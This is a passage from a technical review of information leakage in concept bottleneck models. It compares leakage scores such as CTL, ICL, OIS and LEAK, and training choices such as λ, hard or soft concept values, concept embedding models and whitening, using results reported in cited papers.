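Parisini and colleagues found several faults in the score. It does not measure leaked information about the label. It varies considerably between evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks, and the resulting intervals were too wide to separate models with different amounts of leakage. Hard models also score clearly above zero, about as high as models that leak a lot. One reason may be that the formula squares the differences, so a shortfall counts as much as an excess and an encoder that merely makes mistakes also gets a positive score.

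The OIS also seems to have a narrow range in practice. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares a CBM trained on proper annotations with CBMs trained on annotations from vision-language models. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the CBM trained on proper annotations had a concept score of 0.99 and an OIS of 0.08. A CBM trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers had a concept score of 0.17, but its OIS was only 0.16. The concept score is nominally an AUC, though a value so far below 0.5 suggests some other scaling. The paper's OIS formula sums the squared differences without taking the root, so its values are not comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues.

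The niche impurity score (NIS) extends the idea to groups by measuring how well a set of learned values that excludes concept j can jointly predict concept j. This could reveal information spread over several values. However, Parisini and colleagues found that the score was also high for hard models and, in their comparisons, tended to be lower for the leakier model.

### The CTL and ICL scores

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores that use mutual information instead of trained predictors. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is the excess information of the learned value over the true one about the label, as a share of the label's entropy, with any negative result set to zero:

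$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\}}{H(y)}$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts. Let R(a, b) be the mutual information of two values divided by the geometric mean of their entropies:

$$R(a,b)=\frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score is the amount by which R is higher for the learned values than for the true ones:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\{0,\ R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-R(c_i,c_j)\}$$

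A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts.

Consider a label that is 1 in half of all cases, so that H(y) is 1 bit, and a balanced concept that agrees with the label 75% of the time. The concept leaves an uncertainty of 0.81 bit about the label (the entropy of a 75:25 split), so it carries 0.19 bit. Now suppose that the learned value allows one to guess the label correctly 95% of the time, with the same confidence in every case. The remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bit, the value carries 0.71 bit, and

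$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=0.71-0.19=0.52$$

About half of the uncertainty about the label has disappeared because of something other than the annotated concept.

Parisini and colleagues first checked that hard models score zero, and neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero, whether the concepts in the data were strongly or weakly related. They then compared three pairs of models with nearly identical accuracies but different intervention losses. The two soft models with perfect accuracies from the previous section, trained on the image dataset 3dshapes, had losses of 0.000 and 0.674. Another pair, logit models for dSprites with λ = 5 and λ = 0.5, had the same label accuracy of 0.965 but losses of 0.000 and 0.139. CTL and ICL both identified the leakier model in every pair.

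A broader test used 60 or 70 models trained on each of six synthetic datasets, with varying λ and both soft values and logits. The table gives the correlation of each score with the intervention loss.

| Dataset | Association among true concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites | low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes | low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
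| Tabular | high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL correlates more strongly with the intervention loss than the OIS does on all six datasets, though the difference is tiny on the first version of 3dshapes. ICL does so on only three, so the claim by Parisini and colleagues that both scores systematically outperform the OIS is too strong. They also call the CTL correlation significant on every dataset, but on one it is 0.54 with a p-value of 0.059. Some of the correlation must come from the choice of models, because a very small λ worsens both the leakage and the interventions. The intervention loss can also miss leakage, which limits its use as a standard for judging the scores.

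The scores are meant for comparing models. Parisini and colleagues count model A as leakier than model B if both scores are higher for A, or if one is higher and the other about the same. If the two scores point in opposite directions, the comparison is inconclusive. The scores for single concepts also indicate which concepts are risky to intervene on. In the dSprites pair, the fourth concept leaked about equally in both models, while some of the others differed clearly.

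### What CTL and ICL can get wrong

CTL measures how much information about the label a concept value contains, but the head may not use all of it. Because the sigmoid function is invertible, a logit and its probability contain the same information and in principle have the same CTL. However, a linear head can use the difference between logits of 8 and 5 far more easily than the difference between the corresponding probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.993. Measuring what the head depends on therefore requires an intervention.

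ICL divides by the entropies of the learned values, which can be negative when the values are continuous. For example, a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. The sigmoid also changes the entropy, so the same encoder can get different ICL scores from its logits and its probabilities. CTL avoids these problems because it divides by the entropy of the label. Comparisons between soft and logit models are therefore less reliable with ICL than with CTL.

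Annotation errors can look like leakage. Suppose the presence of a bone spur agrees with a balanced binary label 90% of the time, and so carries 0.53 bits of information about it, but the radiologist's reading is wrong 10% of the time. The reading then agrees with the label only 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. An encoder that learned to detect the actual spur perfectly would have a CTL of 0.21 without leaking anything. This problem affects every score that treats the annotations as the truth, and it matters for the knee data because most concept values there are one radiologist's reading.

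Encoder errors have the opposite effect. If the encoder detects a concept poorly, the predicted value loses some of the information that the true concept carries about the label, and leaked information can fill the gap without producing an excess. The maximum in the formula then sets the result to zero. A low CTL is therefore evidence of little leakage only if concept accuracy is high.

CTL also measures each concept separately, so it can miss information that is only visible in several values together. In the earlier illustration with two copies of a concept, the encoder output c + 0.075u and c − 0.065u, and the head recovered nearly all of u from their difference. If c and u are normally distributed with variance 1, the true c carries 0.50 bit about the label c + u, the first learned value 0.62 bit, and the second 0.41 bit. Setting the second value's negative excess to zero gives an average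 excess of 0.06 bit, although the two values together determine the label completely.

### Conditioning on all the concepts at once

The measure of Makonnen and colleagues would catch that case, because it takes all the concept values together. It is the quantity I(y; ĉ | c) from the definition of leakage, and they estimate it with two classifiers. Classifier b predicts the label from the true concepts, and classifier a predicts it from the true and the learned concepts. On N test examples the estimate is

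$$\hat I(y;\hat c\mid c)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\log a(\hat c_i,c_i)_{y_i}-\log b(c_i)_{y_i}\Big]$$

where the subscript y_i picks out the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The estimate is positive if the learned values make the correct labels more probable.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with one of three concepts missing, the two annotated concepts determine the label in half of all cases, and in the other half both labels are equally likely. The label's uncertainty given the true concepts is therefore 0.5 bit. A model whose learned concept values determine the label would have a leakage of 0.5 bit, the maximum for this task. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing leakage by this maximum, I(y; x | c), to get a number between 0 and 1, but this requires a third classifier with access to the input.

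The measure from Makonnen and colleagues, I(y; ĉ | c), cannot detect drift when the concept set is complete. The true concepts then determine the label, so the learned values cannot add information about it. Take two independent, balanced concepts and a label that is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. The label's entropy is 0.81 bit, and the first concept alone carries 0.31 bit about it. If joint training has turned the first concept's learned value into a perfect copy of the label, its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62, but I(y; ĉ | c) is zero. The results differ because I(y; ĉ | c) counts only information that the true concepts together do not supply, whereas CTL also counts information that has moved into a value from the other concepts.

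The second kind matters as much as the first to someone checking whether the weights still mean what they seem to mean. The two measures are best used together. A high CTL with a conditional leakage near zero suggests that the model is mixing its annotated concepts rather than adding new information.

The estimate depends on good probabilities, so Makonnen and colleagues calibrated both classifiers, adjusting each one's confidence to match how often it is right. They tested the measure on synthetic data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of built-in leakage, comparing three kinds of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, tracked the built-in leakage most reliably. A small neural network became erratic when the data were noisy, and random forests often gave negative estimates, though mutual information cannot be negative. A negative estimate can arise when classifier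 a, which has more inputs, overfits and does worse than classifier b.

In a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft CBMs, the estimate fell as λ rose, as expected. This experiment also used synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet of how well the measure works on x-rays or photographs.

### The gap between two linear classifiers

Debole and colleagues measure leakage through accuracy instead of information. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k they then train two linear support vector machines (SVMs), a standard kind of classifier, to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts. One uses the learned values and the other the true ones. The gap is the difference between their F₁ scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. With Z equal to 1 minus the average F₁ score on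 the true concepts, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,0)$$

A few concepts that are nearly irrelevant to the label should predict it badly, so if their learned values predict it well, those values contain other information. Because the score uses subsets of the concepts, it can detect drift even when the concept set is complete, which the measure of Makonnen and colleagues cannot do. Unlike CTL, it can also detect information spread over several values. But it only detects information that a linear classifier can extract. Debole and colleagues note that the score can be zero when one concept's information enters another's value non-linearly.

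Dividing by Z makes LEAK hard to compare between datasets. If the true concepts have an average F₁ score of 0.60 and the average gap is 0.10, LEAK is 0.25. If their average score is 0.90 and the average gap is only 0.05, LEAK is 0.50.

For a standard CBM, Debole and colleagues report a LEAK of 0.18 on images of 3D shapes, 0.41 on celebrity portraits and 0.10 on the bird data. In the portraits, where the label was gender, the concepts "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most.

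On the birds, LEAK is misleading for another model, a label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores instead of annotations. Its LEAK was only 0.01, lower than the standard CBM's, but its concept score was also much lower (0.25 compared with 0.91). The two models' label scores were almost the same (0.68 and 0.69), so the label-free model's values still identified the species even though they had little to do with the annotated attributes. LEAK measures how much better the learned values predict the label than the true concepts do. It can therefore be near zero even when the values mean something quite different, as happened here because the true attributes already predict the species so well that the learned values did no better.

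### Measuring the values that the head uses

All the leakage scores assume that the label depends on the input only through the measured concept values. Some concept-based models, such as concept embedding models (CEMs), break this assumption. A CEM represents each concept by a vector and computes a probability from it, but the head predicts the label from the vectors. When Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs with a larger λ, the CTL and ICL of the probabilities fell, as they do in a CBM, but the vectors contained more information about the other concepts. Someone who scored only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the leakage was disappearing.

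The same scores can't simply be estimated on the vectors, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the value for a binary concept from the value for a 16-dimensional vector is therefore meaningless. Parisini and colleagues drop the subtraction and compare CEMs only with one another. Interventions can also miss leakage, because setting a concept to "present" selects a vector that the encoder has computed from the image, including any other information in that vector. A CEM can have an intervention loss of zero despite severe leakage.

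According to Skirzyński and colleagues, an energy-based concept model uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, before any intervention, to predict the label. Its concept values could therefore match the annotations exactly, with a CTL of zero, even if the label prediction did not depend on them. In this case, an intervention is more informative than a leakage score. On the robots with concept labels from CLIP, the model was 83.8% accurate without interventions and 66.2% accurate after Skirzyński and colleagues replaced at most one concept value per robot.

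Before computing any leakage score, evaluators should hold the head's concept inputs fixed, swap the image for another one, and recompute the label. If the prediction changes, information is reaching the label by a path other than the concept inputs, and a score computed from the concept values does not measure it.

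## Choosing the training order, the concept weight and the form of concept values

A developer can limit the drift by adjusting the training order, the concept weight λ and the form of the concept values, without changing the label head.

### What separate training removes

Independent and sequential training don't use the label loss to train the concept encoder, which removed most of the leakage in the one-concept knee models. The joint models' mean error for the grade was 0.22 lower than the concept oracle's, compared with 0.05 lower for the sequential models.

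The sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe both the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the oracle. The independent model shares a head with the oracle, yet its error was 0.04 or 0.05 lower for three concepts, so that head did better with the encoder's estimates than with the radiologists' values. One likely reason is that the estimates are continuous, so a severely affected knee may get a higher "bone spur" value than a mildly affected knee with the same annotation. Another is that an encoder trained on thousands of readings can average out some of the errors in a single reading, which would not be leakage.

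### Leakage under sequential training

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, using two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both annotations are always 0 and carry no information about the label. They trained an encoder on these annotations, froze it, and then trained a head on its two output probabilities. The data contained equal numbers of odd and even digits, so a head given the true concept values would be right 50% of the time. The sequential model was right 69% of the time.

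The encoder had learned to give every image a low probability of being a four or a five, but the exact probability varied with the shape of the digit. In this dataset, the images' first principal component (the direction in which they vary most) is enough to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. That component had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" output and −0.67 with the "is 5" output.

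In their other example, each data point has two features and belongs to one of three mutually exclusive concepts. The boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts. The table gives the accuracy of label models with different inputs.

| Input to the label model | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values | 74.5% |
| Predicted concept values, after a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Predicted concept values, without a sigmoid | 95.9% |
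| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder without a sigmoid picked the right concept for only 87.0% of the points, but its outputs predicted the label far better than the true concepts did. Because the concepts are mutually exclusive, the three outputs amount to two independent numbers, and the data also has two features. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted these outputs and saw a mildly distorted copy of the original data, with the label boundary mostly intact.

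A soft value leaks because it encodes the distance to the concept boundary. For a linear encoder with logit z = w·x + b, the signed distance of an input from the boundary is

$$d=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The annotation gives only the sign of d, but the logit also gives its size. A sigmoid keeps this information but maps large distances to nearly equal values, which makes them harder for the head to use. This explains the lower accuracy in the table.

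Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, constructed a simple case of this. Their data form four clusters at different heights:

| Height of the cluster's centre | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both labels are equally common at each concept value, so the true concept doesn't help predict the label. But the concept boundary is a horizontal line between the two middle clusters, so the encoder's output measures height, which separates all four clusters. Lockhart and colleagues used a head that predicts the majority label among the three training examples with the most similar concept values. Its accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with hard ones.

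They also repeated the odd-or-even test with the concepts "is 3" and "is 4", and measured 67.3% accuracy with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones. When they left the threes and fours in the data, the hard model reached 59.6%. This is close to the 60% that the two concepts allow, since they determine the answer for two digits in ten and the model has to guess for the other eight (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The soft model reached 64.2%, so soft values also leak information when the concepts occur in the data.

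Leakage under sequential training depends on the layout of the data and the encoder's design. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn against treating a sequential model's high label accuracy as evidence that its concepts are relevant to the label. In their two-feature example, removing the sigmoid raised accuracy by more than six points without changing the concepts.

### What separate training costs and gains

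The main argument against separate training is its lower label accuracy. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) compared the training orders on the bird data, on AwA2 (photographs of animals with 85 attributes) and on TIL (images of tumour tissue). The table gives label accuracies in percent.

| Training | CUB | AwA2 | TIL |
|---|---|---|---|
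| Independent | 76.0 | 94.9 | 47.4 |
| Sequential | 76.3 | 94.6 | 47.9 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 95.4 | 49.6 |
| Standard network | 82.3 | 96.2 | 51.1 |

Accuracy is lower with independent training than with joint training, by four points on the birds, two on the tumour images and half a point on the animals. Some of that difference probably comes from leakage in the joint model, and a developer who wants faithful weights would have to give up that part anyway.

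In return, correcting concepts generally reduced the label error most under independent training, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023). The paper attributes this to the head having learned from true concept values, the same kind of input that an intervention supplies.

The difference was largest on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concepts annotated by experts. Correcting concepts there increased the label error of both the sequential and the joint models, whichever rule Shin and colleagues used to choose the concepts. The sequential encoder had never received a gradient from the label, so a head trained on soft values can come to depend on them even when the label plays no part in training the encoder. Shin and colleagues suspect that the limited set of concepts contributed to the increase in error.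 Even with all the concepts corrected, about 29% of the predicted labels were wrong, compared with none on the bird dataset.

### Setting the concept weight

Parisini and colleagues jointly trained soft and logit models with low, intermediate and high values of λ. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off before reaching zero. The results for sequential training suggest that some leakage remains because, as λ grows, the encoder approaches one trained on the annotations alone, and the soft outputs of such an encoder still contain the distance to the concept boundary.

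Above a λ of about 10, training often failed. On the tabular dataset, only three of five runs exceeded 90% label accuracy at each of the λ values 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, the leakage of the soft models rose well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues explain that strong concept supervision interferes with learning the label.

That explanation seems incomplete, because only the label loss updates the head, whatever the value of λ. For very large λ, the joint objective also approaches that of sequential training, where the head does not have this difficulty. The runs may therefore have failed because of the learning rate or the number of training steps. If so, switching to sequential training, by freezing the encoder and refitting the head, should restore the label accuracy.

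The effect of a published λ also depends on whether the software adds up the concept losses or averages them. Koh and colleagues add them up, so software that averages them would need a λ of 1.12 instead of 0.01 for the 112 bird attributes, and 10 instead of 1 for the ten knee concepts, to give the concept losses the same weight.

To find the usable range, a developer can train models on a grid of λ values, each a few times larger than the last. Parisini and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 10 for two kinds of data and from 0.001 to 1 for 3dshapes. Each value needs several runs, since some can fail. The developer can then plot CTL, ICL and label accuracy against λ. The usable range begins where the two leakage scores stop falling and ends where some runs lose label accuracy or leakage starts to rise again. Leakage is roughly constant within this range, so the developer can choose the value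 with the best label accuracy.

The label accuracies on this grid can also reveal that the concept set is incomplete, which changing λ cannot fix. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, models with a low λ stayed about as accurate as those with the full set, but accuracy dropped at high λ. A marked drop in accuracy before the leakage scores level off therefore suggests that the model had been using leakage to make up for missing concepts.

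Raising λ further does not fully remove that leakage. In the models with missing concepts, a high λ typically brought CTL down to the level of models with complete concept sets, but ICL remained significantly higher. A high λ was also generally not enough to offset the extra leakage caused by a head too simple for the true rule.

### Hard values and the loss of uncertainty

Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 discards how far the encoder's score was from the concept boundary. It also prevents the label loss from training the concept encoder, because a threshold's output does not change when the score changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. Models with hard (rounded) values therefore usually train the concept encoder and the label classifier separately.

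Parisini and colleagues compared independently trained hard models with jointly trained soft models at a high λ. Each cell gives the percentage label accuracy of the soft model, then that of the hard model.

| Condition | Tabular | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete concepts, suitable head | 98.8 / 99.0 | 93.5 / 94.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| About a third of the concepts missing | 79.9 / 78.7 | 68.2 / 70.1 | 67.5 / 65.3 |
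| Head too simple for the rule | 77.6 / 71.3 | 98.3 / 92.8 | 99.8 / 85.4 |

The soft models had a clear advantage only when the head was too simple and their encoders could compensate. A more flexible head on hard values might reach the same accuracy without hiding part of the rule in the encoder. The 98.8% for the soft tabular models with λ = 10 is hard to reconcile with the failed runs at that λ, unless the figure excludes those runs or the failed runs were of logit models.

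Results for hard values are less favourable on real photographs. Almudévar and colleagues withheld some concepts and compared an ordinary joint CBM with two variants that pass hard values to the head. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects, the CBM's label accuracy was 73.8%, and the variants' were 68.9% and 62.3%. On the bird photographs, it was 77.6%, compared with 75.5% and 73.5%. One proposed remedy is to add a side channel to hard concepts, as Havasi and colleagues did in 2022.

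Hard values also discard legitimate information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with data in which the "present" and "absent" clusters lie on top of each other for label 0, so the concept cannot be determined for any example with that label. An uncertain concept is then good evidence for label 0, but a hard value cannot represent that uncertainty, and the hard model's accuracy was only 51.9%.

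Their solution uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. They kept it on at test time, ran each input through the encoder many times, rounded every output to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. A concept value of 0.7 then means the encoder marked the concept as present in 70% of the runs. This raised accuracy on the overlapping clusters to 95.2%. On the four clusters and the odd-or-even test, where only leakage could help, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and 50.2%, respectively.

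The rounding has to come before the averaging. When Lockhart and colleagues averaged the soft outputs instead, accuracy on the four clusters went back up to 83.7%. The average of rounded outputs still depends on the distance to the boundary, but only where that distance is small enough for the runs to disagree. Lockhart and colleagues tested the method on synthetic clusters and handwritten digits, so its value for photographs or x-rays is still unknown.

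Shin and colleagues tried a similar method at test time. They treated each soft value as a probability, drew five sets of zeros and ones, and averaged the head's predictions. Let p be the soft value of one concept, with the other concepts held fixed, and let f(1) and f(0) be the head's probability for a label when that concept is present or absent. Over many draws, the average prediction is

$$p\,f(1)+(1-p)\,f(0)$$

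f(1) and f(0) both lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.006 between two concept values can change the predicted probability by at most 0.006. With ordinary soft values, a head with large weights could greatly magnify that difference. In tests, both hard and sampled values started with a higher label error than soft values, but the gap narrowed as more concepts were corrected.

Even hard values do not fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together encode a good deal of information about the data.

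### Soft values or logits

For joint training with binary concepts, the evidence favours probabilities over logits. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, switching to probabilities improved the response to interventions but lost about three fifths of the accuracy that joint training had gained over independent training. Optimisation may explain some of this loss, because a sigmoid passes on very little gradient when its output is close to 0 or 1. The loss is also consistent with the earlier calculation that logits give the encoder much more capacity to pass on extra information.

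Parisini and colleagues found that the lowest achievable leakage was higher for logit models than for soft models on every dataset, and that raising λ reduced leakage less in logit models. Both forms leaked heavily at low λ. The researchers recommend a form no more expressive than the annotation, so unbounded values are reasonable for continuous concepts, such as a measured width.

### Concept embedding models

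CEMs, whose head receives a vector for each concept, go in the opposite direction. From the image, the encoder computes one vector for "present", v⁺, and one for "absent", v⁻. It uses the pair to estimate the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a weighted mixture to the head:

$$v=p\,v^{+}+(1-p)\,v^{-}$$

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, so the head receives only v⁺ or only v⁻. To prepare the head for interventions, the method randomly replaces some estimated probabilities with the true values during training.

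Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced CEMs in 2022 to overcome the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A user can read and correct a probability for each concept, while the vectors give the head enough information to predict the label well. In Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's comparison, a CEM was at least as accurate as the standard network on the birds (82.5% versus 82.3%), the animals (both 96.2%) and the tumour images (51.3% versus 51.1%). CEMs also need few annotations. According to Parisini and colleagues, the designers of CEMs found that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged.

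Parisini and colleagues take that last result as evidence that the label information does not come from the concepts. They trained CEMs with 16 numbers per vector on three synthetic datasets, varying λ and the rate of random replacement. If a vector represented only a binary concept, its values across the dataset should form two uniform clusters, but the vectors were also grouped by label at every setting. Label accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and was unrelated to concept accuracy.

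No setting helps because the concept loss applies only to p, a single number, and leaves the rest of the vectors unrestricted. The vectors can therefore gain information about the other concepts as λ rises, even though the true concepts in these datasets were almost unrelated.

Training with random replacements can also make interventions look more effective than the corrected concept alone would justify. In the tabular dataset, the vector for a concept's true state contained more label information than the vector for its false state, so a correction gave the head extra evidence about the label along with the corrected concept.

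These findings come from synthetic data, and results elsewhere are mixed. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reveals about withheld properties that help predict the label, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On CIFAR-10, a CEM removed 27% of the uncertainty about these properties and an ordinary CBM removed 19%. On the bird data, both removed about 4%, and on 3dshapes the CEM removed 16% and the CBM 18%.

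A CEM is unsuitable for someone who wants to read the head's weights, even if it leaks no more than a CBM. A linear head on 16-number vectors has 16 weights for each concept-label pair, and the individual components of a "bone spur" vector have no meaning that a radiologist could check.

### Penalising extra information in a concept value

In their minimal concept bottleneck model, Almudévar and colleagues penalise the extra information that an ordinary concept loss does not. For each concept, the encoder computes a mean μ_j(x) and passes on that mean plus random noise with variance 1. For a binary concept, the penalty compares the distribution of this value with a reference distribution that depends only on the annotation. The reference also has variance 1, and its mean m(c_j) is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

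The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is half the squared difference between the means when two normal distributions both have variance 1. In the notation used here, training minimises

$$L_Y+\lambda\sum_j L_C(\hat c_j,c_j)+\gamma\sum_j\tfrac12\big(\mu_j(x)-m(c_j)\big)^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the data, the divergence is never smaller than I(ĉ_j; x | c_j), the information that the value carries about the image beyond its concept. Pushing the divergence towards zero therefore pushes that information towards zero too.

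This closes the gap that the cross-entropy loss leaves for logits. When the concept is present, the new penalty is 12.5γ for a mean of 8 and 2γ for a mean of 5. The noise also hides small differences between means. If the means for two species differ by 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 mostly hides the difference, and a head with large weights magnifies the noise along with it. Interventions are also simpler, because 3 and −3 are natural values to enter instead of percentiles.

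Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on five datasets, including MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robotic arm. In each, they withheld some properties related to the label. Each table cell gives the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the concept values remove beyond what the true concepts reveal, followed by the label accuracy, both in percent. The last row is for one of the variants with hard values and gives only label accuracy.

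| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Penalty, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Penalty, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |
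| Hard concept values | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |

On the two synthetic datasets, a strong penalty removed all measurable information about the withheld properties and lowered label accuracy to about the level of hard values. On 3dshapes, a weak penalty removed most of the information about the withheld properties (floor and wall colour), but the model still classified every shape correctly. Accuracy with hard values was only about 30%, so information about the shape was still leaking. Measuring information about withheld properties is therefore not a reliable way to detect leakage about the label.

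The penalty did much less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest version reduced the measured information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. About 15% of the concept values there are wrong, and if these mistakes depend on what else is in the image, they carry information about the withheld properties. A penalty cannot remove that information without making the encoder more accurate. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on such varied data. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds under the strongest penalty.

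Interventions also improved penalised models with a low or medium γ more than any of the alternatives, except on AwA2, where all methods performed about equally. In an ordinary CBM, correcting many concepts could increase the label error.

Choosing γ is harder in practice, because a developer cannot measure information about properties that nobody annotated. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the OIS as a substitute, since it had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.90 with that information across the five datasets. Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS is variable, so comparing the penalised model with a hard model is a useful second check. If the penalised model still predicts the label far more accurately than the hard model, its concept values probably still leak information.

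### Whitening and orthogonality losses

Other methods try to separate the concept values from one another. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, replaces one of a network's normalisation layers with a layer that removes all correlation between its output dimensions and then rotates them so that examples of each annotated concept score highest along one chosen dimension. Dimensions without an assigned concept can hold other information.

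Removing correlation does not make values independent. Suppose two unrelated concepts c₁ and c₂ each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the encoder outputs

$$\hat c_1=c_1,\qquad \hat c_2=c_2\,(2+c_1)$$

The correlation between the outputs is zero, but ĉ₂ is 3 or −3 when c₁ is 1, and 1 or −1 when c₁ is −1. Its sign gives the second concept and its size gives the first, so a head can compute both concepts from ĉ₂ alone.

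Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, where the task was to recognise digits below 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" unannotated. They chose a run that had passed the usual checks, including low correlation and an AUC above 0.9 for both concepts. But a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

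This is partly because each dimension in this layer is a grid of values, one for each image position, while the usual checks reduce the grid to a single number. The head's weights were also misleading. They were 0.874 for "is 1" and 0.056 for "is 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

Decorrelation also causes a problem when the true concepts are related. Bone spurs and a narrowed joint space tend to occur together, so concept values that match the annotations must be correlated. A layer that forces the correlation to zero makes at least one value differ from its annotation. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between dimensions instead, but only for concepts that people believe to be independent.

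Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou use an orthogonality loss on the layer just before the concept outputs. Let d₁ be the cosine similarity between the features of images that share a concept's value, and d₂ the similarity between images that differ in it. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{orth}}=(1-d_1)+\mu\,|d_2|$$

where μ is a weight. It pulls images with the same concept value together and pushes images with different values towards a right angle, so that the encoder can classify each concept more easily.

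The loss does not restrict what a concept value contains, because it applies to features that all the concepts share. All photographs of a species in the bird data have the same concept values, so the loss would pull their features together for every concept and reward features that identify the species.

To bring label information into the concept predictor, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also train the shared features to predict the label directly. With both additions, label accuracy on the birds rose from 80.1% for an ordinary joint CBM to 84.1%, above the standard network's 82.3%. Accuracy alone does not show whether this gain comes from better concept detection or from more leakage, so anyone who wants to interpret the model's weights should first compare the model with the concept oracle and test it with interventions.

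## Restricting the weights and form of the label head

A jointly trained encoder can store label information in small differences between concept values, but a linear head needs large weights to use it. Penalising large weights can therefore reduce this leakage, but only under certain conditions. A head that is too restricted can also increase leakage, because joint training then moves part of the labelling rule into the encoder.

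### What the common penalties do

Three penalties are in common use. Each adds a term to the training loss, with the sum running over all the head's weights w:

$$\text{L2: }\ \mu\sum w^2\qquad\quad \text{L1: }\ \nu\sum |w|\qquad\quad \text{elastic net: }\ \rho\sum\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w^2+\alpha|w|\Big]$$

The L2 penalty grows with the square of a weight. Reducing a weight from 10 to 9 lowers the penalty by 19μ, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only μ, so the penalty shrinks large weights but rarely makes any weight exactly zero. The L1 penalty falls by ν in both cases. A weight stays at zero unless moving it away lowers the prediction loss by more than ν per unit, which produces a sparse head, one with many weights of exactly zero. The elastic net mixes the two penalties in proportions set by α.

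When two concepts are near-duplicates, the L1 penalty is the same however the head divides a positive weight between them, so small random variations in the data can determine which one keeps the weight. The L2 penalty is lowest when they share the weight equally.

In joint training, small head weights also limit how much the label loss affects the encoder. The gradient of the label loss with respect to a concept value is never larger than the difference between the largest and smallest weights on that concept across the labels. If every label has a weight of zero on a concept, that gradient is zero.

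### The duplicated concept with a penalty

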